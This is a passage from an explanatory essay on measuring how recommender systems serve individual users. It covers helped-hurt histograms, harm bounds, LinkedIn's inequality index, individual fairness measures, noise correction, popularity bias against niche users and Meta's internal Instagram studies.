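None of these summaries shows how each user's score changes from one system to another. When researchers test on stored data, they can score both systems for the same users and subtract one score from the other for each user. A histogram of the differences shows how many users gained, how many lost, and by how much. Ekstrand and colleagues call this a helped-hurt histogram, after earlier work on search.

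Looking at each user's change in score can lead to a different conclusion from comparing the two separate distributions. In the film experiment, the median score rose by 0.009, but the median individual change was only 0.00004. About 30% of users got worse recommendations, so roughly a fifth had a change between zero and 0.00004, and at most half had a meaningful gain.

An ordinary A/B test can't produce a histogram of how much each user gained or lost, because each user sees only one version. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example in which half of users click under the old version and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have made every clicker stop and every non-clicker start. The data would look the same in both cases, so even a larger test could not tell them apart.

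A company could show the same person the two versions on alternate days, but seeing one version may change how they react to the next. Even if it didn't, the company would be comparing the person's behaviour on different days, because it can't observe both outcomes for the same day.

Kallus's solution is to calculate the smallest and largest share of users that a change could have harmed, where harm means that a user would have clicked under the old version but not under the new one. For users with recorded characteristics x, let a(x) be the click rate under the old version and b(x) the rate under the new one. Averaging over all users gives:

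smallest share harmed = average of max(a(x) − b(x), 0)

largest share harmed = average of min(a(x), 1 − b(x))

The upper limit holds because a harmed user must click under the old version but not under the new one. Without recorded user characteristics, the half-and-half example gives a range from 0% to 50%, which is nearly useless. Recording characteristics can narrow it. Suppose half the users are regulars, whose click rate rises from 90% to 95%, and the other half are newcomers, whose rate falls from 10% to 5%. The average is still 50% under both versions, but the smallest share harmed is now 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%, and the largest is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 10% = 7.5%.

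The company would know that the change harmed at least one user in forty, even though the average effect was zero, but it would not know which users were harmed. The range would be wider for users whose behaviour is hard to predict from the records, such as low-signal users.

*Treatment Effect Risk* (2022) applies the same idea to the average effect among the worst-affected share of users. In the example, between a quarter and three-quarters of the worst-affected tenth of users would have stopped clicking.

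#### Effects by subgroup

The company found the newcomers' loss by comparing click rates within each group. This is the usual way to see how a treatment effect differs from the average across subgroups. The effect for a subgroup is the mean outcome of its members under the new version minus the mean under the old one. *Beyond ATE* (2025) gives the example of an interface feature that helps experienced users but confuses newcomers and drives them away, and warns that subgroup effects are harder to estimate than the overall average.

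Sample size is one reason. In the earlier example, with a million people in each version, the margin of error for the average was about seven seconds. For a subgroup with 1% of users, it is ten times as wide, or just over a minute. A company that checks 100 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about five false alarms if the change affects none of them. And a subgroup effect is still an average, so it can hide people within the subgroup whom the change made worse off.

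Large companies have the data to estimate well how a change affects different users. *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework* (2025) describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, does this using experiments covering hundreds of millions of users. Snap uses the results to choose advertisements and estimate how sensitive users are to advertising. Such estimates could also help identify users whom a new ranker serves worse.

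### LinkedIn's inequality index

Subgroup analysis requires a company to guess in advance which groups might suffer. LinkedIn adopted a method that avoids this by using the Atkinson index, a standard measure of income inequality. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020) explain the method in *Fairness Through Experimentation*. In March 2020, LinkedIn announced that it would check every change to its service for effects on equality (Fortune, 2020).

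If xᵢ is user i's number of sessions, the index is

A = 1 − [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε)) / x̄

Here x̄ is the mean and ε, which can't equal 1 in this formula, expresses how much the company dislikes inequality. When ε is 0.5, the company averages the square roots of the users' sessions, squares the result, divides by the mean, and subtracts the quotient from 1.

If ten users have one session each, the index is 0 because their session counts are equal. If one user instead has two sessions, the average square root of the session counts is (9 + 1.414)/10 = 1.0414, and its square is 1.0846. The mean is 1.1, so the index is 1 − 1.0846/1.1 = 0.014.

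Inequality has increased although nobody lost anything. The index on its own therefore violates the Pareto property, and Diaz makes the same objection to the Gini coefficient, another measure of inequality. Saint-Jacques and colleagues deal with this by using the index to discount the total:

adjusted total = total × (1 − A)

In the example, the adjusted total rises from 10 to 11 × 0.986 = 10.85, so the change still counts as an improvement. A change that doubles the total can lower the adjusted total. If four of the ten users rise to five sessions and the other six drop to none, the total is 20 and the index is 0.6. The adjusted total is then 20 × 0.4 = 8, lower than the original 10.

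#### Choosing the parameter

LinkedIn finds a manager's ε by asking how much total engagement they would give up for a more even split between users. In the example, a company expects a million sessions a week, with 95% of them coming from half of its users. Engineers could bring the split to 70/30, but this would reduce the total, so the manager is asked for the lowest total they would accept. By the formula, an answer of about 910,000 gives an ε of 0.2, and an answer of about 749,000 gives an ε of 0.5. Choosing ε makes this value judgement explicit, which using a plain mean does not.

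Saint-Jacques and colleagues treat a 0.01 rise in the index as equivalent to losing 1% of sessions. This is exact only when all users start out equal. If the index starts at 0.50, a rise to 0.51 lowers the adjusted total by 2%.

In an A/B test, the company computes the index separately for each version and compares the two. This requires only the spread of sessions within each group, not the effect on each user, which can't be observed. The index therefore can't detect users swapping positions. If a new ranker halves some users' sessions and doubles others' so that they exactly swap positions, the index stays the same.

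Whether a change appears to reduce inequality can also depend on who is in the test. Suppose three members have one, eight and nine sessions, and a change tested only on the latter two raises the eight to nine. Inequality within the test falls to zero. Across all three members, the index with ε at 0.5 rises from 0.137 to 0.140, because the member who had eight sessions has moved further ahead of the member with one. LinkedIn therefore also estimates the effect on the index for the whole site.

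#### What LinkedIn found

Saint-Jacques and colleagues applied the method to thousands of experiments over more than a year. Every month, a team picked the experiments that most increased or decreased inequality and met with the people who had run them. Those people often had not intended the effect.

Some changes that appeared neutral still affected certain users. One promoted a particular feature and had no negative effect on other parts of the site on average, but it increased inequality in engagement. LinkedIn eventually cancelled it, although an ordinary A/B test would have given no reason to do so.

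Faster and more reliable pages mostly helped the least active members, perhaps because they had slower phones and connections. Improvements to an app for people with poor connections also mostly helped the least active members. New members who received one or two notifications in their first week became more engaged, and inequality fell because the notifications mainly helped people at high risk of leaving.

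Another experiment sent job seekers an alert within minutes of a suitable vacancy appearing. Engagement rose both for members with strong professional networks and for those with weak ones, but it rose more for the latter. Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest that well-connected people were already hearing about jobs through their contacts. (They altered the published percentages for confidentiality, so only the direction of the effects is informative.)

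A fall in inequality is not always an improvement. LinkedIn also reduced inequality by bundling notifications, which mainly affected its most active members. If those members visited less, the index would have improved without anyone else benefiting. An index of sessions also treats visits as a proxy for satisfaction, so it counts someone who visits once a month and finds what they need as worse off than someone who visits every day out of habit.

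### Whether similar users get similar quality

Equal averages for groups don't guarantee equal treatment of individuals. If half of the women and half of the men score 0.9 and everyone else scores 0.1, both groups average 0.5. *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments on three datasets that recommendations can be very fair to groups but very unfair to individuals.

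The simplest measure for individuals is the standard deviation of their scores:

SD = √[(1/n) Σ (uᵢ − ū)²]

A simple measure of spread is 0 when everyone gets the same quality, but it treats all differences alike, and some may be hard to avoid. A system has little information about a person with five past interactions, and may have few suitable items for someone with unusual tastes. A difference between two people with nearly identical histories is harder to excuse.

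Pairwise User unFairness, or PUF, is meant to capture this. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, define it as an average over all pairs of users:

PUF = average of [similarity(i, j) × |uᵢ − uⱼ|]

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much two users' past choices overlap. Suppose three users score 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2. If the first two have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs have a similarity of 0.1, PUF is (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0)/3 = 0.20. If the two low scorers have the 0.9 similarity instead, PUF is 0.04. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.28 in both cases.

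#### How other measures did in the tests

The 2026 paper compared PUF with existing measures using seven recommenders and four datasets, one on music, one on short videos and two on films. In one test, the researchers began by giving every user as many relevant items as possible, then at each step replaced the lists of another 10% of users with irrelevant items. They expected unfairness to peak when half the users had irrelevant lists and to disappear when all of them did.

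Only PUF and the standard deviation followed this pattern. The Gini coefficient, which is the average difference between pairs of users divided by twice the mean, kept rising. Two measures of envy, meaning how much better off a user would be with somebody else's list, also kept rising, though one rose only slightly. A third envy measure hardly changed. UF, an older measure of whether similar users receive similar items, also hardly changed, because it doesn't depend on whether the items are relevant.

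To see why the results differ, consider a simplified version in which a user with a good list scores 1, a user with a bad list scores 0, and every pair of users has a similarity of 0.2.

| Share of users with bad lists | Gini | Standard deviation | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.036 |
| 100% | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

The researchers' test assumes that a system that gives 90% of users bad lists is as unequal as one that gives 10% of users bad lists. The standard deviation and PUF score the two systems the same, but Gini does not. Whether this counts as a failure is debatable. In the first system, only 10% of users receive all the benefit, and many people would call that far more unequal.

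The result for UF is harder to justify because, in another test, UF did not distinguish fair data from unfair data. The researchers arranged artificial data so that the most similar users had the smallest differences in quality (the fair arrangement), then reversed it (the unfair arrangement). PUF was close to 0 in the fair arrangement and higher in the unfair one, while UF stayed at about 0.8 in both.

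PUF also has problems. On the short-video data, where few users had much in common, all seven recommenders scored 0.0003 or less, compared with about 0.02 to 0.06 on the film data. The least accurate recommender on the videos had the lowest PUF, because quality varies little between users when a system serves nearly all of them badly. A company would therefore have to use PUF alongside a measure of overall quality.

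Weighting by similarity also means that poor recommendations for niche users barely affect the total, because someone whose history resembles nobody else's has a similarity near 0 with everyone. This may be fair if the catalogue has nothing for them, but it is the wrong result if the catalogue has suitable items and the system fails to find them.

Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, complains that researchers often propose fairness measures without establishing which recommendations would produce the best or worst score. As a result, when two systems have different fairness scores, we may not know whether the difference is large.

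### When the spread is partly noise

All these measures take each user's score as given, so luck in scores based on few interactions can make the spread look larger than it is. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved this for groups of people, and the algebra is the same if each group is a single user:

expected observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance

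Sampling variance is how much a user's score would vary by chance if the company repeated the measurement. For a click rate p measured over m views, it is p(1 − p)/m.

Suppose half of all users click on 2% of items and half click on 6%. The true standard deviation of click rates across users is 2 percentage points. If each user sees 25 items, sampling adds an average variance of 0.00152 to the true variance of 0.0004, for an observed variance of about 0.00192. The observed standard deviation is then 4.4 points, more than twice the true figure. With 400 views per user, the observed standard deviation would be 2.2 points.

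Lum and colleagues at Twitter used simulations to test six common measures of difference between groups, including the variance, the gap between the best and worst groups, and an inequality index related to those used for incomes. All six overstated the true differences, and splitting the same 5,000 people into more and smaller groups increased the error. Measuring differences between individual users is an extreme case, because each group is one person. Such a measure could make light users look more unequally served than heavy users only because the company has less data on each light user.

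#### Correcting the spread

Because the size of the error is known for the variance, a company can subtract it:

corrected variance = observed variance − average estimated sampling variance

In the example, 0.00192 − 0.00152 gives the true value, 0.0004. The subtraction requires a good estimate of each user's sampling variance, which isn't possible for a user with a single view.

Confidence intervals need a further correction. Analysts often compute them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data and recalculates the statistic each time. The original data already contain noise, and resampling within each group adds more. Lum and colleagues simulated a model that was equally accurate for 100 groups of 50 people each, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 runs, the bootstrap's 95% intervals for the variance never included zero, even when each resampled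 variance had been corrected once. After a second correction, they included it 99.7% of the time.

The double correction can change a conclusion. On American census data, a model that predicted who had a high income seemed to differ significantly across age groups and across races in how many high earners it correctly identified. After the double correction, the researchers could no longer rule out that the differences were zero.

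#### Shrinkage

Correcting the variance shows how much users really differ, but not which of them are badly served. For that, statisticians use shrinkage, which moves each score towards the mean by an amount that depends on how noisy it is:

adjusted score = mean + w × (observed score − mean)

w = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)

With 25 views per user, w is 0.0004/0.00192 = 0.21, so a user with no clicks gets an adjusted rate of 4% + 0.21 × (0% − 4%) = 3.2%, instead of 0%. With 400 views, w rises to 0.81, so a user with an observed rate of 2% gets an adjusted rate of 2.4%. That is much stronger evidence of poor service than no clicks in 25 views.

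The same principle applies to subgroups in an A/B test. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) gives a rule for correcting predicted effects that are systematically wrong for some groups. The rule scales each correction by the strength of the evidence for it, because estimates for small groups are noisy and applying every estimated correction in full can make the predictions worse.

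Shrinkage understates the spread of quality across users, whereas raw scores overstate it. In the example, the true standard deviation is 2 points, but the raw rates have one of 4.4 and the adjusted rates one of 0.9. A histogram of adjusted scores would therefore make a company's service look more equal than it is. Shrinkage would also move the score of a light user who really was badly served most of the way back to average, because there is little data on that user. Shrinking towards the mean of similar users, such as other newcomers, reduces this error when the company's groupings reflect real differences in quality.

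#### Measuring again

Collecting more data on the same users solves the problem more directly. About 41% of the users in the example would click on none of their first 25 items. Roughly three-quarters of these users have the 2% click rate and a quarter have the 6% rate, so together they would click on about 3% of their next 25 items. That is below the 4% average, which shows that the system does serve some of them worse, but it is well above the 0% observed in the first sample.

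Two samples also give the true variance without a formula for the noise. If the noise in one week is unrelated to the noise in the next and users' true rates stay the same, the covariance between their scores in the two weeks equals the true variance. This works for NDCG and survey ratings as well as clicks. However, it covers only users who stay for both weeks, and those the system serves worst may already have left.

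## Which users are poorly served, and whether averaging is the cause

To find poorly served users, researchers first have to decide which users to compare. Academics have mostly grouped people by taste, because they can identify it from stored ratings and purchases. Companies can also survey their users and then look up what the system showed them.

### People with niche tastes

In *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019) used a million MovieLens ratings of about 3,900 films by 6,040 people. They counted the fifth of films with the most ratings as popular, then ranked users by the share of popular films in their histories. They called the bottom fifth of users niche, the top fifth blockbuster-focused, and the rest diverse. Unpopular films made up more than half of a typical niche user's history, while popular films made up more than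 85% of a typical blockbuster-focused user's history.

The researchers then generated ten recommendations per user with several algorithms and compared these with the user's history. They defined a film's popularity as the share of users who had rated it, and measured the change for each group:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

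Niche users had the largest lift under every algorithm, but the formula exaggerates the difference between groups because it divides by the average popularity of the films each group already watches. Suppose that average is 10% for niche users and 30% for blockbuster-focused users. If an algorithm recommends films that are ten points more popular to everyone, the lift is 1.0 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. However, the share of popular films also rose more for niche users. Popular films made up less than half of their histories but most of their recommendations, while blockbuster-focused users' share was already so close to 100% that it could hardly rise.

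Popular recommendations aren't necessarily bad. A fan of obscure documentaries may enjoy a hit they missed, and Abdollahpouri and colleagues did not compare accuracy between the groups. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) made that comparison for readers. Most algorithms recommended mainly popular books to readers with niche or diverse tastes, and gave them less accurate recommendations than other readers got. About 83% of users had such tastes, meaning that unpopular books made up at least a fifth of their histories. A follow-up on films, *User-centered Evaluation of Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2021), found that recommendations did not match even blockbuster-focused users' taste for popular items well, but the mismatch was much worse for niche users.

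More recently, Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, tested methods that protect users' privacy by randomly altering their data or by adding noise during training. They also compared results across nearly the same three taste groups, for films on MovieLens and for Arizona businesses on the review site Yelp. Niche users had the lowest NDCG with all four recommenders on both datasets. With one neural network trained with noise, niche users scored about 0.4 on films and 0.3 on Yelp, while diverse users scored about 0.7.

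Privacy protection can widen this gap but does not seem to be its main cause. As Parsarad and Wagner weakened the protection, overall scores rose because the models ranked popular items better. Scores for unpopular items stayed low throughout, and niche users' scores soon stopped rising.

#### Matching the mix of genres

The same study also limits the earlier findings. Parsarad and Wagner measured miscalibration, which is how far the mix of genres in a user's recommendations departs from the mix in their history:

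miscalibration = Σ p(g) × ln(p(g) / q(g))

Here p(g) is the share of genre g in the history and q(g) is its share in the recommendations, blended with 1% of p(g) so that the formula never divides by zero. If a user's history is 70% drama and 30% comedy and the recommendations reverse those shares, the result is 0.33. If the recommendations contain none of the user's genres, the result is the maximum of ln 100, or about 4.6.

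For films, niche users had the worst miscalibration with every model. On Yelp, niche users had the worst miscalibration with two models, and blockbuster-focused users had the worst with the other two. The claim that niche users get less accurate lists has therefore held up better than the claim that their lists always fit their interests worst.

### Active users, women and men

Gaps between users can follow gender and activity level as well as taste. The new algorithm that Ekstrand and colleagues tested on film ratings narrowed a gap between women and men. Li (2023), in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, compared several measures of ranking quality as training targets. Training on a measure that gives each position in the list a fixed fraction of the weight of the one above it improved recommendations for users in general, but more active users tended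 to benefit more. Such a change widens the gap between more and less active users without making anyone worse off, so it is still an improvement by the Pareto property.

These are all tests on stored data. Outsiders can rarely check whether a large platform serves some of its users worse, but leaks and lawsuits have made two internal Meta studies public.

### What Instagram showed unhappy teenagers

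Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (October 2025) described unpublished Meta research. According to the longer version of the report in Deccan Chronicle, Meta surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Its researchers then manually sampled the content each teenager had seen over three months.

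| | Teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies (223) | The others (926) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that focused on bodies or related to eating disorders | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All the sensitive content the researchers looked for | 27% | 13.6% |

If all the teenagers saw equally many posts, the average for the first kind of content was (223 × 10.5% + 926 × 3.3%) / 1,149 = 4.7%, which is not close to the 10.5% rate of the smaller group and is above the 3.3% rate of the larger one. On that assumption, the 223 teenagers with the higher rate made up 19% of the sample but saw 43% of this content.

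The researchers warned that they could not tell whether such posts made teenagers feel bad, since teenagers who already felt bad might have looked for them. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician who reviewed the research for Reuters, thought the method was robust and pointed out that much of what people see on social media comes from the feed rather than search. But a feed can reflect what a person has followed or lingered on.

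Whichever way it ran, the gap is unlikely to come from a model that neglected a minority in favour of the majority. A system that treated everyone as the average teenager would have shown both groups the same 4.7%. The gap is easier to explain if the system responded to differences in behaviour and treated attention as a sign of interest, which is the proxy problem. Averaging would matter only afterwards, by hiding the gap from a company that looked only at the mean.

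Meta could not have found it with its usual tools either, because its existing screening software, built to catch posts that broke its rules, missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the study. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone told Reuters that the research showed Meta's commitment to improving its products, and that the company had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers since July 2025.

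*US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* (Bell, 2026) reports that Meta has begun to let American teenagers opt out of Instagram's algorithm, as part of a settlement with state attorneys general. This may make better evidence about the cause possible. If teenagers who felt bad about their bodies saw far fewer such posts after opting out, that would suggest that the posts had come from ranking. If little changed, the accounts they followed would be a likelier source. The teenagers who opt out will not be a random sample, so Meta would need to compare each person's feed before and after the change.

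### Counting views and counting users

Meta defines prevalence as the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. When Meta began reporting prevalence for bullying, *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) described the metric as a benchmark for the company's progress. In May 2025, *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) still described prevalence as low and largely unchanged for most problem areas.

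Social Media Today reports that a complaint on behalf of 33 states contrasted Meta's hate speech figures with the company's own surveys. By Meta's count, only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech, but in an internal survey, an average of 19.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

Both figures can be correct. If each view has a probability p of containing hate speech, independently of the others, then the chance that someone sees at least one case in n views is

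1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.001, a user needs only 214 views, or about 31 a day for a week, to have a 19.3% chance of at least one encounter. For someone who sees 100 posts a day, or 700 a week, the chance is 50%.

In practice the cases are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The table shows what the same 0.1% prevalence could mean on an invented platform where every user has 700 views a week.

| Whose feeds contain the hate speech | Users who see any in a week | Average number seen by each of them |
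|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, at random | 50% | 1.4 |
| A fifth of users' | 19% | 3.6 |
| One user in fifty's | 2% | 35 |

The same prevalence figure fits all three rows. Asking people only whether they have seen any hate speech would make the first row look the worst, although each affected person in the last row sees about 25 times as much as each one in the first. To tell the rows apart, a company would need to know both the share of users affected and how many cases each of them sees.

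#### The survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021, Meta surveyed a random sample of Instagram users about 22 kinds of bad experience. The survey slides (Meta, 2024) became public as a court exhibit, and Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded* puts the number of responses at 270,000. Meta asked each person about five of the 22 experiences, and 51.6% had encountered at least one of the five in the previous week. The share would have been higher if Meta had asked everyone about all 22.

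Seeing too many political posts ranked 12th among the problems by the share of users affected, but 7th when Meta multiplied that share by how often it happened to them. A minority of users evidently saw many political posts they didn't want.

Age made a large difference. Among people aged 16 and 17, 57.3% reported at least one problem, as did 54.1% of those aged 13 to 15, but only 31.2% of those aged 45 and over. Boys and girls also reported different things. Among the youngest group, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, while 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls had been the target of bullying. (Meta asked for people's age last, so it had this only for the two-thirds who finished the survey.)

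Arturo Béjar, who ran Facebook's safety engineering until 2015 and later consulted for Instagram, brought early results to Meta's executives. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), he told a Senate subcommittee that 51% of users had a bad experience each week, 1% of those reported the content, and 2% of those who reported it got it taken down. Out of 10,000 users, 5,100 would have a bad experience, 51 would report it, and about one would get the content taken down. The researchers later lowered one of the early estimates, the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, from 24.4% to 13%.

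The survey is a good measure of how unevenly problems with Instagram are spread among its users, but only a rough measure of how well the feed serves them. The 22 problems included app crashes, hacked accounts and too many advertisements, and 68.6% of the unwanted advances came through direct messages, which no ranking algorithm had chosen.

Instagram's Adam Mosseri raised a broader objection in a deposition, where he called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic". Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026), which covers another result of the 2021 survey, quotes the remark. People may misremember when something happened, or may call a post hateful when a reviewer would not. But a count of rule-breaking posts can miss problems that people do experience. In Béjar's years at Facebook, well over 90% of the problems that people reported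 did not violate its policies, and half of the experiences that teenagers rated most intense involved content that looked harmless to an outsider. The gap between the two hate speech figures therefore comes partly from arithmetic, and may also come partly from counting different things.

### The argument that averaging is to blame

The teenagers' case shows that an average can hide badly served users. To say that averaging causes the bad service is a stronger claim. Li makes much the same argument as Hashimoto and colleagues. In Li's version, people with unusual tastes supply too little data to influence the model.

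For averaging to be the main cause, different users' data must pull the model in different directions, and the model must be able to serve the neglected users better when their data is given more weight. Li allows for other influences, and one of the propositions attached to the thesis is that bias originates in the data, while its effect depends on the model.

Item-based neighbour methods offer a partial test of whether averaging during training causes the drift towards popular items, because they don't minimise an average error. They count which items the same people tend to choose, then recommend those that go with the user's history. If averaging caused the drift, these methods should be free of it. In tests by Abdollahpouri and colleagues, however, an item-based method raised the popularity of recommendations more than every other method tested except a list of the most popular films.

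*Quantifying User Coherence* (Soumm, Fournier Montgieux and colleagues, 2024) also found that the item-based method, which doesn't minimise average error, gave the most mainstream recommendations to the people with the most niche histories, with correlations from −0.32 to −0.69 across four film datasets. Two models that do minimise average error followed users' tastes better, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.69. This evidence is limited because the item-based method worked very badly on some of the datasets, and the researchers chose every algorithm's settings by average accuracy. Still, it shows that recommendations can drift towards the mainstream without an averaged training objective. Popular items have more data, so a method that merely counts will also favour them.

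### Too little data about the user

A simpler explanation is that the system has too little data on these users. If so, recommendations should improve as a person's history grows, and niche users should have short histories.

Soumm and colleagues tested seven algorithms on nine datasets. They hid each test user's last choice and checked whether it appeared among the top 20 recommendations. They estimated how the chance of success changed with three features of the user's history: its length, how unpopular its items were, and how well the items went together. The table gives the results for EASE, a simple linear model. Each figure is the change in that chance, in percentage points, when one feature rises by a standard deviation and the others stay the same. Items per user is each dataset's number of interactions divided by its number of users.

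| Data | Items per user | Longer history | Less popular items | Items that go together less well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 129 | 0 | +3 | −25 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | 94 | 0 | +6 | −16 |
| MovieLens, 10 million ratings | 83 | −4 | −13 | −4 |
| Amazon toys | 20 | +16 | −20 | −26 |
| Amazon music | 10 | +21 | −16 | −23 |
| Second-hand fashion | 11 | +30 | −14 | −22 |

A longer user history helps a lot in shops, where people have bought ten or twenty things, but not at all on film sites, where they have rated about a hundred films. This fits the idea that once a recommender has enough information about a person, more adds little.

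Abdollahpouri and colleagues found that niche film viewers had the longest histories of the three groups, so a lack of data can't explain why they get worse recommendations. At least on MovieLens, this contradicts Li's expectation that people with unusual tastes will supply less data. One reason niche viewers have long histories is that only about 780 of the 3,900 films count as popular, so at least half the history of anyone who rates more than 1,560 must be unpopular films. Some "niche" users may simply have watched a very large number of films.

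The system may instead have too little data about the items. An average film in the Netflix data has more than 3,000 viewers, while an average product in the Amazon toys data has about eight buyers, and a rare one has fewer. Soumm and colleagues suggest that this lack of data is why a taste for unpopular items lowers accuracy in shops.

These comparisons are between people who differ in more than the length of their histories. A cleaner test would delete part of some users' histories at random and measure how much worse their recommendations became, while keeping those users' weight in training constant. If every purchase counts equally in training, a user with few purchases gives the model less data and also has less influence over it, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effect of having little data from the effect of averaging.

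### Nothing suitable in the catalogue

Perhaps the catalogue contains little that some users would like, in which case no recommender could satisfy them. To check, a company could see whether these users find good items by other means, such as search or a friend's advice, or it could add suitable items and see whether their recommendations improve.

Niche users on MovieLens have long rating histories, which is evidence against the explanation that the catalogue has too little to suit them. That explanation may still apply to someone who has already seen the best of what interests them. It is harder to test on other platforms, because a person who finds nothing suitable will probably leave, and datasets often exclude people with very few ratings. Parsarad and Wagner, for example, removed everyone with fewer than five.

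### Tests that favour popular items

The scores could also be wrong. Tests on stored data credit an algorithm only for finding what people chose, but people can choose only what they have come across, and they come across popular items more often. An algorithm therefore gets no credit for suggesting an obscure film that a niche user would love but has never heard of.

In a study by Parsarad and Wagner, the neural network that usually had the best NDCG, the standard measure of accuracy, also had by far the worst miscalibration on Yelp. Its miscalibration was above 3, while every other model's stayed below 1, and niche users fared worst. The researchers think it scored well by recommending popular businesses, at the expense of what users were interested in. If so, NDCG gave higher scores to recommendations that matched users' interests less well.

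Soumm and colleagues found that the popularity of the hidden item made little difference to the chance of success once they controlled for how well the item fitted the user's history. In the smaller MovieLens dataset, each standard deviation of poorer fit reduced that chance by 22 percentage points, while each standard deviation of lower popularity raised it by two. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that popularity in the test data accounts for everything, because their measure of fit depends partly on popularity.

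To find out whether niche users are less satisfied, a company could ask niche and mainstream users to rate their own recommendations, including some items chosen at random, and compare the ratings with their NDCG. If niche users were just as satisfied, the gap in NDCG would be a fault of the test. None of the film, Yelp or shopping studies included such ratings.

### Taste that is hard to predict

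The strongest rival explanation is that some people's choices are difficult to predict from other people's. In most of the rows of the table above, the largest or second-largest effect belongs to how well the items in a history go together, which Soumm and colleagues call coherence. They define two measures. Mean surprise shows how unpopular a user's items are, and mean conditional surprise shows how rarely other people combine them:

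S(u) = average over items i of −ln(share of users who chose i)

CS(u) = average over pairs i, j of −ln(share of those who chose j who also chose i)

The pairs include each item with itself, which adds zero. Some invented histories of two films show how the measures differ:

| History | Share who watched each film | Share who watched both | Surprise | Conditional surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts of a hit series | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.11 |
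| Two unrelated hits | 50% | 25% | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Two films by an unknown director | 1% | 0.8% | 4.61 | 0.11 |
| Two unrelated rarities | 1% | 0.01% | 4.61 | 2.30 |

A user who has watched two films by the same little-known director has very unusual tastes but is easy to serve, because almost everyone who has seen one of the films has seen the other. A user who has watched two unrelated hits looks more mainstream but gives the system less information about what to recommend.

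Across the nine datasets combined, every algorithm did badly for the least coherent users, and the choice of algorithm made little difference for them. The better models had higher averages mainly because they did better for coherent users.

These results suggest that much of the apparent neglect of niche tastes comes from recommenders' difficulty with incoherent tastes. The two are hard to separate in film data because people with niche histories also tend to have incoherent ones. One measure accounts for 67% to 86% of the variation in the other, so small differences in the data could change which one appears responsible. That may be why the larger and smaller MovieLens datasets give opposite answers. Retail data offer a better test because customers with niche tastes usually have more coherent ones, and incoherence still has the larger effect there.

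#### Unpredictable people and small groups

A person with a high conditional surprise can still be predictable. Suppose 30% of users have watched film A and 30% have watched film B, but only 2% have watched both, and these 2% belong to a small community in which everyone loves both films. Only 0.02/0.30, or about 7%, of those who watched B also watched A, so the community's members count as incoherent, even though anyone who knew the community could predict their choices perfectly.

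Li's argument could be entirely right for these people. A model that minimises average error may not learn a pattern that holds for one user in fifty, but it might if those users' data counted for more. Extra weight would not help someone whose combination of tastes nobody else shares, because it would give the model nothing more to learn. Researchers have long called such users "grey sheep". A company could tell the two groups apart by checking whether its incoherent users resemble one another.

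A platform could train a separate model for its poorly served users. If that model serves them better than the shared one, other users' influence on the shared model was making their recommendations worse. If it doesn't, the problem is their own data or the catalogue.

Soumm and colleagues ran this experiment, but on the users who were easiest to serve, the most coherent tenth of Netflix users. They compared models trained only on these users with models trained on everyone. Training only on these users raised the share of hidden films that appeared in the top 20 from 53.0% to 56.0% with EASE, and by 1.8 to 5.5 points with the other four algorithms.

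Users' data therefore do pull a shared model in different directions, which is the first premise of the averaging argument. But the users who lost from sharing a model here were among the best served, and the incoherent majority's data acted as noise for them. It is still unknown whether the least coherent users would gain from a model of their own or lose what little the shared model learns from everyone else. Soumm and colleagues say that designing models that serve these users well is an open problem.

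## Whether serving the worst-served users costs the average

Researchers have tried several ways of training a model to improve results for badly served users, and most report little or no harm to other users. That would be surprising if ordinary training already achieved the lowest possible average loss, because reducing one group's loss would then raise other users' losses by at least as much in total. If everyone gains, the old model's average loss was higher than it needed to be. If the old model's average loss was already as low as possible, one group's gain either makes results worse for other users or is due to chance.

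### Making the model remember each user

In *Leave No User Behind*, Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021) started from a model that predicts star ratings from written reviews. The model compresses each user's reviews into a short list of numbers, does the same for each item's reviews, and predicts the rating from the two lists. A model trained only to predict ratings may keep what many users have in common and drop what is unusual about a few, because keeping the common features reduces the average error most.

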